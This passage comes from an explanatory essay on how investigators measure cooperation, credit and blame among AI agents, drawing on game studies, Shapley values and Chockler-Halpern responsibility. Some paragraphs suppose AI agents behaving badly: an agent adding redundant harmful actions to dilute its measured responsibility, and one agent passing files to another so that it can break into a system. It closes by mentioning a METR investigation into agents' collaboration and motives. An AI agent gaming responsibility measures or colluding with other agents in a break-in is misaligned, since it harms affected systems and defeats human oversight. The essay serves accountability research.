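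The researchers also counted how often an agent ignored a partner's offer, such as an onion left on the counter. In the optional layout, the agents left between 70% and 98% of people's offers unused, compared with 37% to 41% in the other layout. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the agents fail to adapt to partners who want to cooperate, which is likely, but the count doesn't establish it. A cook may leave an onion on the counter only to free its hands, and its partner may ignore the onion because a dispenser is closer.

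More reliance on partners isn't always better. When Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive interdependence, three of the agents learned to rely on their partners more, but their reward for the task stayed about the same. The researchers consider this a success because the added cooperation didn't hurt the team's performance. But the additional handoffs didn't produce noticeably more soup, so an agent trained this way may pass an onion that it could just as well have carried.

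The key-and-lock game shows another limit of the measure. P1's step opens the lock, and P2's move to the left requires an open lock, so the two actions are interdependent. Unlike peakedness, the measure gives no credit in the late case, because P2 never uses the path. But read literally, the definition doesn't count P1's help as constructive even in the detour case, because the goal is only for both players to reach the target, not for the lock to be open. The measure is better suited to teams that pass objects along than to teams whose members clear the way for each other.

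Measuring influence is enough to judge how a team worked together in a particular game, provided the evaluator also checks that the influence was useful. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent will help a new partner, or help when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, needs a measure closer to intention. Biswas and colleagues came closer to this by testing agents with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter. COLE ignored 89% of the onions, and HSP and FCP ignored all of them, so whatever coordination these agents showed with copies of themselves didn't carry over to this partner.

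### An agent's credit depends on what replaces it

Evaluators of larger teams usually want to know which agent matters most. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that the answer depends on what the evaluator puts in the agent's place. They compared removing the agent, asking a language model to judge what would happen without it, running it on a different model, and giving it an improved prompt.

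The researchers calculated each agent's Shapley value and measured how evenly the credit was spread, from 0 if one agent had all of it to 1 if every agent had the same amount. These results are for a team that solved planning tasks under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and combines the output.

| What happens to the agent | Evenness of credit |
|---|---|
| A language model imagines its absence | 0.42 |
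| Removed | 0.58 |
| Given an improved prompt | 0.81 |
| Run on a different model | 0.93 |

Removing the orchestrator can stop the whole team from working, so the orchestrator gets much of the credit. If it is run on another model instead, the team still has an orchestrator, and the differences in credit between agents become much smaller. Someone who asks how important the orchestrator is could therefore be asking whether the team needs an orchestrator at all or whether it needs this particular one.

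Imagining an agent's absence took much less computation but was unreliable. The language models' predictions about individual tasks were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because they predicted success where the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. A language model given the record of a team's work may therefore misjudge which agents made the difference.

Credit also depends on what counts as a good result. In a team of agents that gives medical advice, Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind each agent in turn. Replacing the Specialist agent's model slightly lowered the team's diagnostic accuracy but raised its medical ethics score by 0.06, more than any other replacement did. Replacing the models of three agents chosen this way raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without affecting accuracy. Removing the three agents that ranked highest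 for removal lowered it by 4.6 points.

No replacement is neutral, but one may match what the evaluator plans to do, and Lu and colleagues recommend using that comparison. In one of their tests, a team could improve only one agent's prompt. Choosing the agent by the effect of removing it led to a success rate of 44.2%, while choosing it by the effect of an improved prompt led to 48.0%.

### When either agent would have been enough

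An investigator starts with an outcome and works back to the agents that produced it. Checking whether the outcome would still have happened without each agent, one at a time, can fail to identify any of them. Suppose either of two keys opens a lock, and P1 and P3 each step on a different key at the same moment. The lock would still have opened if either agent had been absent, so by this test neither contributed. Neither would be to blame if the lock had been holding back something dangerous.

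Lu and colleagues found the same problem in a team for office tasks, where two agents had the same role. The second agent added nothing to the full team, so comparisons with the full team gave most agents credit close to 0. Shapley values, which also include comparisons with smaller teams, gave them some credit.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose asking how far an agent was from making the difference. Count the smallest number $k$ of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on this agent's action. Its degree of responsibility is

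$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

With the two keys, P1's step would have been decisive if P3 had stayed off its key. That is one change, so P1 and P3 each have a responsibility of 1/2. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have had to switch sides before any remaining vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the result had been 6 to 5, each voter in the majority would have had a responsibility of 1.

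| Situation | Credit per agent, removing one at a time | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either key is enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both keys are needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| An 11–0 vote | 0 | 1/11 | 1/6 |

Only the Shapley values always add up to the whole outcome. With degrees of responsibility, two agents can each be fully responsible when both were needed. That seems right for blame, since the second person to sign an order doesn't halve the guilt of the first. But the shares of a bonus or a fine have to add up to the total.

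### Decisions made one after another

Timing complicates this because later agents react to earlier ones. Suppose P1 steps on its key first, and P3 sees the open lock and walks past the other key. P3 is then like Billy, who would have thrown his rock if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. If the game is replayed without P1's step and P3 can react, P3 steps on the other key and the lock still opens. If P3's actual behavior is held fixed instead, the lock stays closed, so P1's step is decisive and its degree of responsibility is 1. The first replay shows whether stopping P1 would have prevented the outcome, and the second shows who brought it about.

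In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) studied such dependencies among agents that act repeatedly and see only part of their surroundings. They found that some well-known definitions of a cause give counterintuitive results in this setting, and proposed one that accounts more explicitly for how agents' actions depend on each other. They also argue that an agent's responsibility should reflect how many of the causes it took part in, and whether it could manipulate its degree of responsibility.

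An agent could make each of its harmful actions look less serious by adding redundant ones. Suppose P1 blocks the only corridor P2 can use. P2's failure depends on that one action, which has a responsibility of 1. If P1 also blocks the corridor in a second place, removing just one block would no longer save P2, and each action's responsibility falls to 1/2. To avoid this, an investigator has to consider all of P1's actions together.

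In *Agent-Specific Effects* (2024), Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues measure the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' responses. One of their test cases simulates sepsis treatment. If an AI system recommends a treatment that a clinician can overrule, the recommendation's effect on the patient depends on the clinician's response. If the patient gets worse, an investigator will want to know how much of the harm came through that response.

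Teng and colleagues measure responsibility for harm that may not have happened yet. They compare the risk created by a car's action with the risk expected from a safer policy that stays close to the car's normal behavior, and count only increases. A car that raises one neighbor's risk by 3 and lowers another's by 3 has a responsibility of 3, not 0. Counting only increases suits safety, because protecting one driver doesn't excuse endangering another. The measure also covers near misses.

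### Do investigators need to know what the agents intended?

An agent's influence is enough to identify which action to prevent, but not to assign blame. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the agent's expected degree of responsibility given what it believed before acting. They describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of whom knows which. The one with the live bullet is fully responsible for the prisoner's death and the other nine aren't responsible, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

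This definition accounts for beliefs but not aims, so a marksman who hopes to kill the prisoner and one who hopes his own bullet is a blank are equally to blame. To tell them apart, an investigator would need a definition of intention, such as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, and evidence about what each marksman wanted.

Whether an AI agent intended to help another matters for prevention as well as blame. Suppose one agent leaves files in a shared folder and a second uses them to break into a system. If the first was only storing its work, closing the folder solves the problem. If it was trying to help with the break-in, it may find another way to pass on the files, just as Bratman's Terror Bomber would follow the children to another school.

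METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a group of OpenAI agents in August 2026 and had to judge both their collaboration and their motives. Its evidence included records of the agents' actions, their written reasoning and the messages they exchanged.
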